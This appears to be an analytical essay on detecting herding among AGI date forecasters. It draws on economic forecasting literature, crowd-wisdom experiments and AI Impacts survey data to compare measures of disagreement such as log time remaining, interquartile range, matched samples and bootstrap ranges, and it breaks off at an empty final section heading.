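# Using the spread of AGI date forecasts to test for herding

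## Herding, AGI forecasts and why their spread might matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, so each group of forecasters sets its own. People have been forecasting its arrival for years, and after 2020 the predicted dates became much earlier. In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about 50 years. By February 2026, they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2033. Both figures come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Every group in the review had shortened its estimates.

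Agreement among AGI forecasters is stronger evidence if they reached similar dates separately than if they followed one another. When a thousand people give dates and most are near 2033, an outsider has something like a thousand opinions to go on if each person worked out a date separately, but only ten if 990 of them took their date from the other ten.

AGI forecasts can move closer to the present without moving proportionally closer to each other. Suppose one forecaster expects to wait 20 years for AGI and another 60, and both then halve their wait, to 10 and 30. The second wait is still three times the first. Copying should narrow the differences between forecasters, so the spread of forecasts matters more here than how soon the dates fall.

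*Herding* means moving a stated forecast towards other people's forecasts by more than the information in them warrants. A forecaster who says 2060, then learns that a colleague with years of work on chip production says 2040, may be right to move to 2050, because the colleague may know something the forecaster doesn't. Going all the way to 2040 to avoid looking foolish would be herding. *Anti-herding* means moving a stated forecast away from the consensus, for instance to stand out. *Inflation Forecasts and Forecaster Herding* (Pierdzioch, Reid and Gupta, 2014) describes both in terms of a private forecast that nobody else sees. A herding forecaster publishes a number between the private forecast and the consensus, and an anti-herding forecaster publishes one further from the consensus than the private forecast. Both are hard to detect because only the published number is visible.

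### Why forecasters might follow one another, or refuse to

One standard explanation for herding is the fear of being wrong alone. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private hint about whether the investment will pay. Smart managers get informative hints and dumb ones get noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. Employers judge both managers by their decisions and the result. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to get the same hints, including wrong ones, so two managers who contradict each other both look dumber. The second manager therefore does better to copy the first even when their hints disagree, because if the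 investment fails, employers know that two smart managers could have made the same mistake.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the assumption about matching hints is mostly unnecessary. Let α be the starting probability that the investment is good. Let p and q be the chances that a smart manager gets a good hint when the investment is good and when it is bad, and let z be a dumb manager's chance of a good hint in either case. Scharfstein and Stein had fixed z = αp + (1 − α)q, which makes a good hint equally likely for smart and dumb managers. In the symmetric version of the model, that holds only if α is one half. Suppose instead that α is slightly above one half, and that the first manager gets a good hint and invests, but the second gets a bad one. The two hints cancel, so success is still the likelier outcome. Since a manager whose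 choice matches the outcome looks smart, the second manager invests too. Reputation could therefore pull AGI forecasters together even if they don't share methods or mistakes. The analogy is imperfect, because employers in the model eventually see the result, whereas nobody can yet score a date for AGI. It isn't obvious whether that makes forecasters more or less timid.

Information cascades can occur even among people who don't care about their reputation. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who each accept or reject something. Each has a private hint that is right with probability p, and sees what everyone ahead chose but not why. The first person follows the hint. The second follows their own hint if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin.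 If the first two both accept, the third should accept even with a hint to reject, because two acceptances outweigh one contrary hint. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their hint, so everyone behind is in the same position and should also accept. Even with hints barely better than a coin toss, the chance that ten people avoid a cascade is under 0.1%. The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For hints that are right 70% of the time, that is about 75%, only slightly better than the 70% one person would achieve by following their own hint.

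Two things limit how far this applies to AGI dates. First, in their review of the later literature, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that cascades don't normally arise when people can choose from a continuous range. A date is such a choice, so a forecaster with mildly pessimistic private information can say 2036 instead of 2033, which reveals that information to others. A milder effect is still possible, in which private information moves the stated date only a little. Second, people in a pure cascade are not herding, strictly speaking, because each gives earlier choices exactly the weight they deserve. Herding begins when later people count copied choices as independent opinions, which seems an easy mistake to make with a long list of similar dates.

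Some forecasters gain by departing from the consensus, which is called anti-herding. Pierdzioch and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happens because a forecaster's pay depends on publicity, or on publishing the single best forecast at one moment. A forecaster who is alone in being right doesn't have to share the credit. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, add the wish to signal superior information to clients. Their evidence on forecasts for nine currencies is mixed but leans towards anti-herding. Among South African inflation forecasters, Pierdzioch and colleagues found herding when inflation was volatile and signs of anti-herding when it was calm. So one can't assume that professional forecasters herd. If some AGI forecasters herd while others seek attention with unusual dates, their effects on the overall spread could offset each other.

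### What happens when people see each other's guesses

The main reason to treat spread as a possible sign of influence is a laboratory experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). It involved 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, or how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds, for two they saw the average of all twelve answers, and for two they saw everyone's answers from every earlier round. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, smaller sums for estimates up to 40% out, and nothing for agreeing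 with each other.

Most guesses of this kind cluster at low values, but a few are enormous. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, for example, and the average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic scale to measure the group's diversity (the variance of its estimates) and its collective error (the squared distance between the group's average and the truth). When students saw other people's answers, diversity fell sharply over the rounds, but collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also moved nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, and the students grew more confident. When students had no information about others' answers, diversity and collective error changed little.

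There are wrinkles. Collective error did dip slightly, mainly where students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues put this down to the enormous guesses, which dragged the average up and so pulled the mostly low estimates towards the truth. The groups that saw nothing also seem to have started out more diverse. More important for AGI forecasts is an identity that holds for any set of squared errors:

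average individual error = collective error + diversity

If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, the average student's guess must have moved closer to the truth. The fall in diversity also doesn't prove that anyone copied too much. A student who knows little about Swiss crime and sees eleven other guesses should move towards them, and if all twelve students moved straight to the average, the average would not change. Still, the students had no incentive to conform and converged merely because they could see one another's answers. An outsider who saw only the last round would have taken their close agreement as stronger evidence than it was.

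Later work disputes the more pessimistic half of this result. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared groups with different patterns of communication. They found that in decentralised networks, group estimates became more accurate even as individual beliefs grew more alike, while error was more likely to grow where a few central people dominated. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that decentralised groups ended up with the smaller error when first guesses followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but centralised groups did when there was a long tail of very high guesses. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling paper, calls the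 question of whether social influence is good or bad overall "ill-defined", since the answer depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was to begin with.

AGI dates are probably among the long-tailed cases. 80,000 Hours notes that some AI researchers expect human-level machines within a few years and others in hundreds of years. A handful of widely read forecasters could therefore, in principle, be improving the crowd's forecasts. A narrow spread may be a sign of influence, but it can't be used to determine whether that influence made the forecasts worse.

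### Where the AGI forecasts come from

A careful forecast of AGI is usually a *probability distribution*, which assigns chances to a range of dates instead of naming one year. In February 2026 the combined Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These dates are the distribution's 25th *percentile* and its 50th percentile, or *median*. The median of a group's dates is the middle one when they are put in order, with half the group earlier and half later. Disagreement means the spread of individual medians across forecasters, which differs from the uncertainty each forecaster expresses. A forecaster can be very unsure, with a distribution that stretches over a century, and still have the same median as everyone else.

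Three sets of forecasts cover the years since 2020. Metaculus lets anyone forecast when AI will pass a four-part test that includes robotic skills, and it has collected nearly 2,000 forecasts. Forecasters can revise their dates at any time. The site displays the combined forecast, so newcomers can see it before entering their own. The median date has fallen from roughly 2070 to 2033, though it rose by two years over the year to February 2026.

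The AI Impacts surveys, led by Katja Grace, go to thousands of researchers who have recently published on AI. They ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys run occasionally, including in 2022 and 2023. Respondents answer without seeing each other's answers, though some will have read the results of an earlier survey. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

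The remaining forecasts come from prominent individual modelers and small teams, who publish their dates and reasoning openly, at times of their choosing, and can read one another's work first. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 in its 2023 forecast, which 80,000 Hours describes as considerably earlier than the team's view in 2022. One of its leaders, Eli Lifland, later worked on the AI 2027 project, whose forecast gave "superhuman coders" roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. Because the two forecasts have Lifland in common, treating them as two separate opinions would be overcounting.

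This arrangement loosely resembles the Zurich experiment. Metaculus users see a summary of the crowd's forecasts, modelers can see individual answers, and survey respondents see neither while they answer. If seeing other people's answers drives forecasts together, the spread of survey answers should narrow least. But the Zurich students were randomly assigned to conditions and faced the same questions under every condition, whereas AGI forecasters chose where to forecast and answer different questions about different kinds of AI.

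### Shared evidence draws forecasts together too

A bigger obstacle is that forecasters who never read each other can still converge because they see the same events. Suppose one forecaster predicts AGI in 2040, and another predicts 2080 because they believe language models will never write working code. When a model that writes working code comes out, the first forecaster, who expected it, keeps the 2040 date, while the second moves to 2050. The gap between their forecasts shrinks from 40 years to ten without any contact between them.

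AI forecasters certainly reacted to shared news after 2020. In 2022, surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, they said 2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks AI may have already done it in 2023. Metaculus users and modelers saw the same releases, so their forecasts could have moved together without herding. Allayioti and Garratt raise the same problem about currency forecasters, who may cluster for many reasons unrelated to the consensus.

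A fall in disagreement suggests herding only to the extent that it exceeds what shared evidence alone would have produced. This *excess narrowing* can also have other causes. For example, if the people with the latest dates stop answering, the remaining dates will be closer together even though nobody has changed their mind.

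## How to measure disagreement between forecasters

Finding excess narrowing requires measuring disagreement at two dates, and whether it appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the measure used. Economists have dealt with this problem for decades in surveys of inflation and growth forecasts, and much of their advice applies to forecasts of AGI dates.

### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

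Published AGI forecasts often merge many people's probability distributions into one *pooled distribution*, usually by averaging the chances they give to each year. A pooled distribution works like a lottery in two steps: pick a forecaster at random, then pick a date at random from that person's distribution. The date can fall far from the overall average because the forecaster was unsure, or because the forecaster's view is unusual. Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed treating combined forecasts as mixtures of this sort. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) then splits into two parts:

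variance of the pooled distribution = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

The variance within forecasters is their stated uncertainty, and the variance between their means is their disagreement.

Suppose one forecaster's distribution centres on 2030 and another's on 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The average variance within forecasters is 5² = 25. Each mean is 10 years from the midpoint of 2040, so the variance between forecasters is 10² = 100. The total variance is 125, which gives the pooled distribution a standard deviation of 11.2 years. Now suppose both forecasters settle on 2040 but become less sure, with standard deviations of 10 years each. The variance between them falls to zero, but the pooled standard deviation only falls to 10 years. The pooled standard deviation can also shrink when disagreement hasn't changed. If both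 forecasters stay at 2040 and their individual standard deviations return to 5 years, the pooled figure halves to 5 years.

*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) gives an example in which the pooled distribution doesn't show whether forecasters disagree. In the first scenario, one forecaster is certain that inflation will be between 2% and 3%, and the other is certain that it will be between 3% and 4%. In the second, both forecasters think the two ranges are equally likely. The pooled distribution is the same in both scenarios, even though the forecasters agree only in the second.

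Individual uncertainty probably obscures disagreement more in pooled AGI forecasts than in pooled inflation forecasts, because a single AGI forecaster's distribution can stretch over decades. If each person's standard deviation is 20 years and their means have a standard deviation of 8, the pooled standard deviation is 21.5 years. If their means were identical, it would still be 20. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022), a review of economic forecasting surveys, cites a finding by Wallis that changes in pooled variance mainly reflect changes in disagreement. That finding may not carry over to AGI, because people forecasting next year's inflation don't have decades of stated uncertainty to hide those changes.

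The pooling method also affects the measured spread. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, distinguishes averaging the probabilities for each year from averaging the years for each probability. For bell-shaped forecasts centred on 2030 and 2050, averaging the probabilities gives the standard deviation of 11.2 years above. Averaging the years gives a curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 5, which no longer reflects the disagreement. For every milestone Adamczewski examined, taking the median forecast also gave a more concentrated distribution than averaging the probabilities. A publisher who changed methods between two surveys could therefore report a narrower spread even if the forecasts had not changed.

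One cannot infer how uncertain forecasters are from how much they disagree, or the reverse. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) expresses total forecast uncertainty as disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks common to all of them. For example, two people who agree completely about AGI can both be very unsure whether a war will interrupt chip production.

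The remedy is to collect each forecaster's central estimate separately and measure the spread of those estimates. Medians are better than means for AGI, because a small chance of a very late date can make a mean centuries later. The variance formula holds exactly only for means, so it is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring disagreement in real AGI forecasts. Each published date also needs checking, because Clements and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives a single number may intend a mean, a median or a most likely value. For a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so a list that mixes the two can show differences between forecasters who agree.

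### Years or log time remaining

When forecasters' waits all shrink by the same proportion, the predicted dates move closer together in years, even though the longest wait is still the same multiple of the shortest. Measuring spread in *log time remaining*, the logarithm of the years between the forecast and the predicted date, avoids this problem. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 10 years is as far from 20 as 40 is from 80. Halving every wait therefore moves all the forecasts by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Taking the logarithm of the calendar year instead would be useless, because 2080 is only 2% more than 2040, and that percentage depends on when the calendar starts.

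The table compares four things that could happen to three forecasters who expect to wait 20, 40 and 80 years for AGI.

| What happens | Waits afterwards (years) | Latest minus earliest | Latest divided by earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20, 40, 80 | 60 years | 4 |
| Everyone halves the wait | 10, 20, 40 | 30 years | 4 |
| The outer two move towards the middle | 28, 40, 56 | 28 years | 2 |
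| Ten years pass and nobody changes a date | 10, 30, 70 | 60 years | 7 |

If the gap between forecasts is measured in years, a general shortening of timelines looks almost the same as real convergence, but the ratio distinguishes them. The gap falls to 30 years with general shortening and to 28 with convergence. Because AGI forecasts moved much earlier after 2020, a herding test that used only years would probably find narrowing whether or not forecasters copied each other.

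Some evidence also suggests that people think about AGI dates in multiples. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, an online discussion from 2020, one participant started from the rule of thumb that a thing has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research was then 64 years old, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. The rule gave waits of 21.3, 64 and 192 years at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, each three times the one before. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* plotted forecast probabilities against the logarithm of the years since 2022 and got a nearly straight line. The commenter expected estimates of the wait to follow a *lognormal* distribution, which is a bell curve on the log scale. These are informal remarks by two people, so I would base the choice of scale mainly on the arithmetic in the table.

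The log scale has its own fault, shown in the last row of the table. Even if nobody revises a date, the measured spread grows as time passes, because every wait shrinks by the same number of years and the shortest wait shrinks by the largest proportion. For forecasts of 2030 and 2060, the waits in 2020 are 10 and 40 years, a ratio of 4. By 2028 they are 2 and 32 years, a ratio of 16, and a year later the ratio is 31. Once 2030 has passed, the wait for the earlier forecast is negative and has no logarithm. Small revisions to dates close to the present also look large on this scale. Moving a date from one year away to six months away counts as much as moving it from 80 years away to 40.

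A measure in years tends to exaggerate convergence when dates are falling, while a log measure can hide it when early dates are getting close to the present. Log time remaining is the better default for 2020 to 2025, but the result in years should be reported too, because a narrowing that appears on both scales is more convincing than a narrowing on just one of them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Cross-Sectional Forecast Dispersion* data, from a long-running American survey of economists, likewise include one measure of spread in the original units and another as a percentage difference.

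### Which statistic to use

The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, which takes every forecast into account. Because it squares each forecast's distance from the average, a few very distant forecasts can determine the result. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents estimated how long it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation. The median answer in Adamczewski's tables was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. A standard deviation in years would be meaningless for these answers. Taking logarithms first helps a great deal, though it doesn't work for answers of "never".

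The *interquartile range* is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It doesn't depend on how extreme the outermost answers are, so forecasters in the outer half of the group can herd without changing it. Suppose nine forecasters expect waits of 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 45, 60, 100 and 200 years. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 12 and 60. Now suppose the two with the shortest waits move to 12 years and the two with the longest move to 60, perhaps because they dislike standing out. Four of the nine have moved towards the crowd, but the interquartile range is still 48 years. The standard deviation of the log waits falls by 40%, from 1.21 to 0.73.

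The *median absolute deviation* is the median distance from the group's median. In the example, the median wait is 30 years, and the typical forecaster's distance from it falls from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 2, so the statistic reflects some of the movement. But because it uses only distances from the median, it doesn't show whether the early or the late forecasters moved. It is also unaffected by changes within the most distant half of the forecasts.

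A *ratio of percentiles*, such as the 75th percentile of the waits divided by the 25th, expresses the interquartile range of the log waits in a form that is easier to read. In the example it is 5 both before and after. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th covers more of the group, but among forty forecasters it depends on roughly four people at each end. Some economists compromise by using half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, according to Clements and colleagues. The full distance covers about two thirds of the forecasters, and for a bell curve half of it equals the standard deviation.

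All of these measures reduce a group to one number, so two opposed camps can have the same spread as one broad crowd. Clements and colleagues also describe a measure for individuals, which is the average distance between one person's forecast and everyone else's. It is useful in testing for herding because it can show who moved. If the spread falls because two outliers have joined the majority, the explanation may be something those two people read or learned, whereas a common cause is more likely if everyone has moved slightly towards the middle.

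### The same people answering the same question

The spread of a group's forecasts can change when its members change, even if nobody revises a forecast. Engelberg and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an average. Suppose two forecasters expect 4% inflation and two expect 2%, so the average is 3%. If one of the low forecasters skips the next survey, the average rises to 3.3%, and if one of the high forecasters does, it falls to 2.7%. A reader would mistake either shift for a change of opinion.

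New forecasters can change the spread of AGI dates even when none of the existing forecasters change their minds. Suppose five forecasters expect waits of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years, so the 75th percentile is four times the 25th. If four more join with waits of 35, 40, 40 and 45 years, that ratio falls to about 1.3. If the four instead expect waits of 5, 5, 200 and 200 years, it rises to 16.

The membership of a forecasting panel can change a lot between surveys. Engelberg and colleagues studied the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1992 to 2006, when an average of 34 people took part each quarter. Over any two surveys a year apart, 43 or 44 people answered at least one, but only about 25 answered both. Forecasters also differed from one another in lasting ways. Those who were unusually unsure about inflation in one survey tended to be unusually unsure four years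 later, so replacing one forecaster with another usually affected the results.

They advise following individuals or, failing that, comparing only the people who answered on both occasions. For AGI dates, this means computing the spread only for these *matched forecasters*. Matching may leave few people. When the survey's staff looked in 2004 for forecasters who had answered every round since 1999, they found none. Those who do remain may also be unusually committed, and such people may have unusual views about AGI.

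Restricting the comparison to matched forecasters can also hide herding by newcomers. If newcomers to Metaculus copy the combined forecast on display, the copying shows up only in the full crowd, because the matched group excludes them. A narrowing among matched forecasters means that people revised their dates towards one another. If only the full crowd narrows, the newcomers' dates are close to the middle of the old crowd's, either because they copied or because they arrived after the same news.

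Forecasts that nobody has updated cause a similar problem. If a 2025 dataset includes a date that someone entered in 2021 and never revisited, part of the measured disagreement comes from when the forecasts were made. It is safer to count only forecasts that people made or confirmed within a short window, such as three months.

The forecasts being compared must also answer the same question. In the previous analysis that Adamczewski reports, the pooled forecast from the 2023 AI Impacts survey reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI but in 2110 for *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, even though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. A list that combined HLMI answers from some people with FAOL answers from others would therefore show a great deal of disagreement, much of it due to wording. If most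 of the FAOL answers were missing from the next list, the forecasters would seem to have converged.

Even the form of the question affects the answers. Half the survey's respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer for replacing retail salespeople was 50% by 2043. Among people who gave years, about 85% of the answers for a 50% chance were earlier than 2043. A comparison over time should separate the two groups, or at least keep them in the same proportions.

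### Sampling error

The spread of a small group's forecasts will vary by chance, and the *bootstrap* is a simple way to estimate by how much. From a list of 30 forecasters, an analyst draws 30 names at random, allowing repeats, computes the spread of their forecasts, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a rough range for the spread. To test a change between two years, the analyst computes the change in each round and checks whether the middle 95% of the changes includes zero. If the same people forecast in both years, each draw should include both of a person's dates. Where several forecasters work as a team, it is better to draw whole teams, since teammates' dates aren't separate opinions.

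A rough formula for sampling error shows how large a group has to be to detect a fall in spread. If log waits follow a bell curve, the sampling error in the natural logarithm of their standard deviation is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of forecasters. Comparing two separate groups of the same size multiplies the error by √2. The table gives the smallest fall in spread that can be distinguished from chance at the usual 95% level. The fall must be larger when spread is measured by the interquartile range, which uses less of the data, and the interquartile figure for ten forecasters is only approximate.

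| Forecasters at each date | Fall needed in the standard deviation of log waits | Fall needed in the interquartile range of log waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 64% |
| 25 | 33% | 48% |
| 100 | 18% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 10% |

With ten forecasters, measured disagreement would have to fall by about half to be distinguishable from chance. Even if the true fall were that large, a test would miss it about half the time. A finding of "no significant narrowing" among a handful of prominent modelers is therefore almost no evidence against herding.

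Matching helps if forecasters keep their relative positions. When the correlation between their log waits at the two dates is 0.9, ten matched forecasters are enough to detect a fall of about 25% in the standard deviation, whereas without matching the fall would have to be 48%. Engelberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between inflation forecasts a year apart. At that correlation, the smallest detectable fall is 44%, so matching hardly helps.

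The bootstrap accounts only for random variation in which forecasters were sampled. It assumes they are a random sample from some larger population, and Engelberg and colleagues found no grounds for that assumption even in an official survey with a managed panel. Well-known AGI modelers are even less like a random sample, since people often become well known because of their forecasts. For a group like that, it helps to remove one forecaster at a time and check whether the result holds.

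### A checklist

Anyone comparing the spread of AGI forecasts at two dates should choose the scale and statistic before looking at the results, since trying every combination will usually turn up one by which the spread narrowed.

- Use each forecaster's own median. Don't use the width of a pooled distribution.
- Measure waits from the day of each forecast, and give the spread in log time remaining with the spread in years beside it.
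- For a large crowd, use the interquartile range as the main statistic and check it against the standard deviation of the log waits. For a small group, rely more on the standard deviation and look at who moved.
- Keep to one definition of AGI and one form of question.
- Report matched forecasters and the full crowd separately, with the number of people in each.
- Give a bootstrap range, and state the smallest fall that the sample could have revealed.

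## What extreme answers and opposed camps do to the measure

Some survey respondents expect human-level machines in thousands of years, or never, and a few such answers can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Forecasters may also divide into opposed camps, in which case a single figure for the whole group describes neither.

### A few answers can swamp the rest

Adamczewski gives the median and mean raw answers from the people in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who gave years instead of probabilities.

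| Milestone and chance | Median answer (years) | Mean answer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 | 41 |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 | 1,310 |
| HLMI, 90% | 50 | 457,000 |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 | 508,000 |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 | 784,000 |
| FAOL, 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 |

The largest means probably come from a coding decision. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years. About 387 people answered the FAOL question in this form, and three such answers would give a mean of about 775,000, close to the 784,000 in the table. The mean of 1,310 for HLMI must have another cause, because one "never" would have pushed it above 100,000. One answer of "a million years" would account for most of it.

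Grace and colleagues found that the 100 million figure had little effect on the survey's headline results. Those results average probabilities, and a person who expects to wait 100 million years contributes a probability of about zero for every date this century. The standard deviation in years, however, is about 8.8 million if three of 387 people are at 100 million years and the rest give ordinary waits. Coding "never" as one million years would cut it to 88,000. If one of the three people skipped the next survey, the standard deviation would fall by 18%, which an analyst might mistake for convergence. But it would hardly change if the other 384 people all copied one another and settled on exactly 70 years.

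Such answers still matter on the log scale. Judging by the middle 70% of the FAOL answers, the natural logarithms of ordinary respondents' waits have a standard deviation of about 1.1. Adding three people who answer 100 million years raises it to about 1.7. Those three, fewer than 1% of the respondents, then contribute more than half of the variance.

### What to do with "never"

The easiest solution is to use percentiles. A person who says "never" expects a longer wait than anyone who gave a date, so the analyst can rank that answer last without giving it a number. The 75th percentile then stays finite as long as fewer than a quarter of the group say "never". But the interquartile range can miss changes within the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. For example, it would stay the same if the share saying "never" fell from 20% to 5% because people had adopted dates later than the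 75th percentile.

Another solution is to treat very late answers as *censored*, which means that the analyst knows a value lies beyond some limit but not where. Medical researchers do this with patients who are still alive when a study ends. For AGI, an analyst might set the limit at 200 years and record every later answer, including "never", as "more than 200". To estimate the spread, the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve on the log scale, and finds the version that best fits both the exact waits and the number of people beyond the limit. It no longer matters whether someone typed 5,000 years or 100 million. But the result depends on the assumed shape, and the limit has to be the same number of years in every survey. Treating "never" as a very late date may also be wrong, since some people who say it may think the milestone is impossible.

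That last problem is a reason to report the share of people who say "never" separately, alongside the spread among everyone else. Analysts need to read the two figures together. Suppose nine forecasters expect waits of 20 to 60 years and a tenth says "never". If the tenth changes to 300 years, the group has moved closer together, but the spread among people who gave dates rises because it now includes the 300-year forecast. An analyst who looked only at the dates would wrongly conclude that disagreement had grown.

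Dropping extreme answers or replacing them with less extreme ones is riskier. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers using *trimmed means*, which drop a fixed share of the answers at each end. That works well for comparing averages, but a herding test that drops the outliers can't show whether they moved toward the other forecasts. *Winsorising*, which replaces extreme values with a chosen limit, has a similar problem. Adamczewski tried it on the survey's probabilities and called the limit "a highly subjective choice that massively affects the results".

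For a large survey, the best main measure is probably the interquartile range with "never" ranked as the latest answer, reported alongside the share of "never" answers and checked against a censored estimate.

### When the date comes from a fitted curve

The respondents who gave probabilities never stated a date. For FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. Someone who gave those three answers has a median wait of more than 50 years, but the analyst can't estimate how much more without fitting a curve and extending it.

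The choice of curve can matter a lot for that person. The Weibull, gamma and lognormal, three standard curves for waiting times, can each pass through 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years. Each then gives a chance of less than 1% at 10 years, which a respondent could easily round to zero. But they imply median waits of about 140, 160 and 230 years, respectively. Changing the curve between two surveys could therefore change the measured disagreement even if no one changed an answer.

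The AI Impacts surveys have used gamma curves since the first survey in 2016, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. The survey's analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. A five-point miss therefore counts the same at 50% as at 99%, although the miss at 99% can turn a small chance of a long wait into almost none. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

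A fitted curve can also create a tail. Gamma curves always reach 100% eventually, so they cannot represent a 60% chance that FAOL will never happen, and the fit turns that doubt into a very late date.

Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the pooled forecast barely changed. That is reassuring for the headline dates, but a herding test needs each person's median, and errors that cancel out in an average can still distort the distances between people. The distortion should be small for respondents who gave years, because the worst errors he found were at their 10% and 90% points. These respondents also stated their medians, so the test can use those without fitting a curve.

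Combining fitted curves can also hide a split in the group. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, combined curves by taking the median of each parameter. If the group has two camps, the median of one parameter may come from a different camp than the median of the other, and the combined curve could describe a forecast that nobody made.

A herding test can avoid most of this by using the raw 50% answers from people who gave years. For people who gave probabilities, it can track the share who gave at least a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within a fixed number of years. This measure is cruder, but it doesn't require guessing their forecasts for the 22nd century.

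### Probabilities near 0% and near 100%

Adamczewski also used each respondent's curve to find the probability of FAOL by particular years. For 2040 and 2060, most of these probabilities were close to zero, with a tail of higher values. For 2080 and 2100, there was one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and he described opinion as "extremely polarised". A majority thought FAOL nearly certain by 2500. He found no comparable split for HLMI in any year.

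The FAOL result could come from two camps or from one broad crowd. For example, five forecasters might have median waits of 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 years, with each certain that AGI will arrive within ten years of their median. Their medians are evenly spaced, so there are no camps, but if asked for the chance of AGI within 60 years, they would answer 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%.

More generally, suppose the medians form a single bell curve on the log scale, and each forecaster's own distribution is also a bell curve on that scale. For a date near the middle of the group, probabilities cluster near 0% and 100% if the medians have a larger standard deviation than each person's own distribution. If the two standard deviations are equal, the probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the medians have a smaller standard deviation, most probabilities fall near 50%.

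This may explain why FAOL looked polarised and HLMI didn't. Among people who gave years, the FAOL medians have a spread of about 1.1 on the log scale. The median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance were 40 and 100 years, which suggests that a typical person's own distribution has a standard deviation of only about 0.36. For HLMI, the spread and the standard deviation are both about 0.9. So we would expect two clusters for FAOL and a fairly even spread for HLMI, even if neither question had divided researchers into camps. This calculation is rough because the median 10% and 90% answers needn't come from the same people.

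The way the question was asked may have added to the split. Adamczewski's histograms seem to combine people who gave years with people who gave probabilities. Among those who gave probabilities, at least 85% put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 60% or less, and the median answer was 10%. Among those who gave years, at least 15% expected a 90% chance within 35 years. The cluster near 100% therefore probably contains more people who gave years, and the cluster near 0% more who gave probabilities. The survey assigned the two forms of the question at random, so that part of the polarisation wouldn't reflect different beliefs about AI.

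Forecasters whose median dates are far apart can also give probabilities that don't look polarised. If one has a median of 10 years and another has a median of 80, but both are very uncertain, they might give AGI a 70% and a 30% chance within 28 years. Adamczewski's clusters don't show whether forecasters fall into two camps about *when* AGI will arrive. To find out, one has to look for two peaks in their median dates.

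### How camps hide herding

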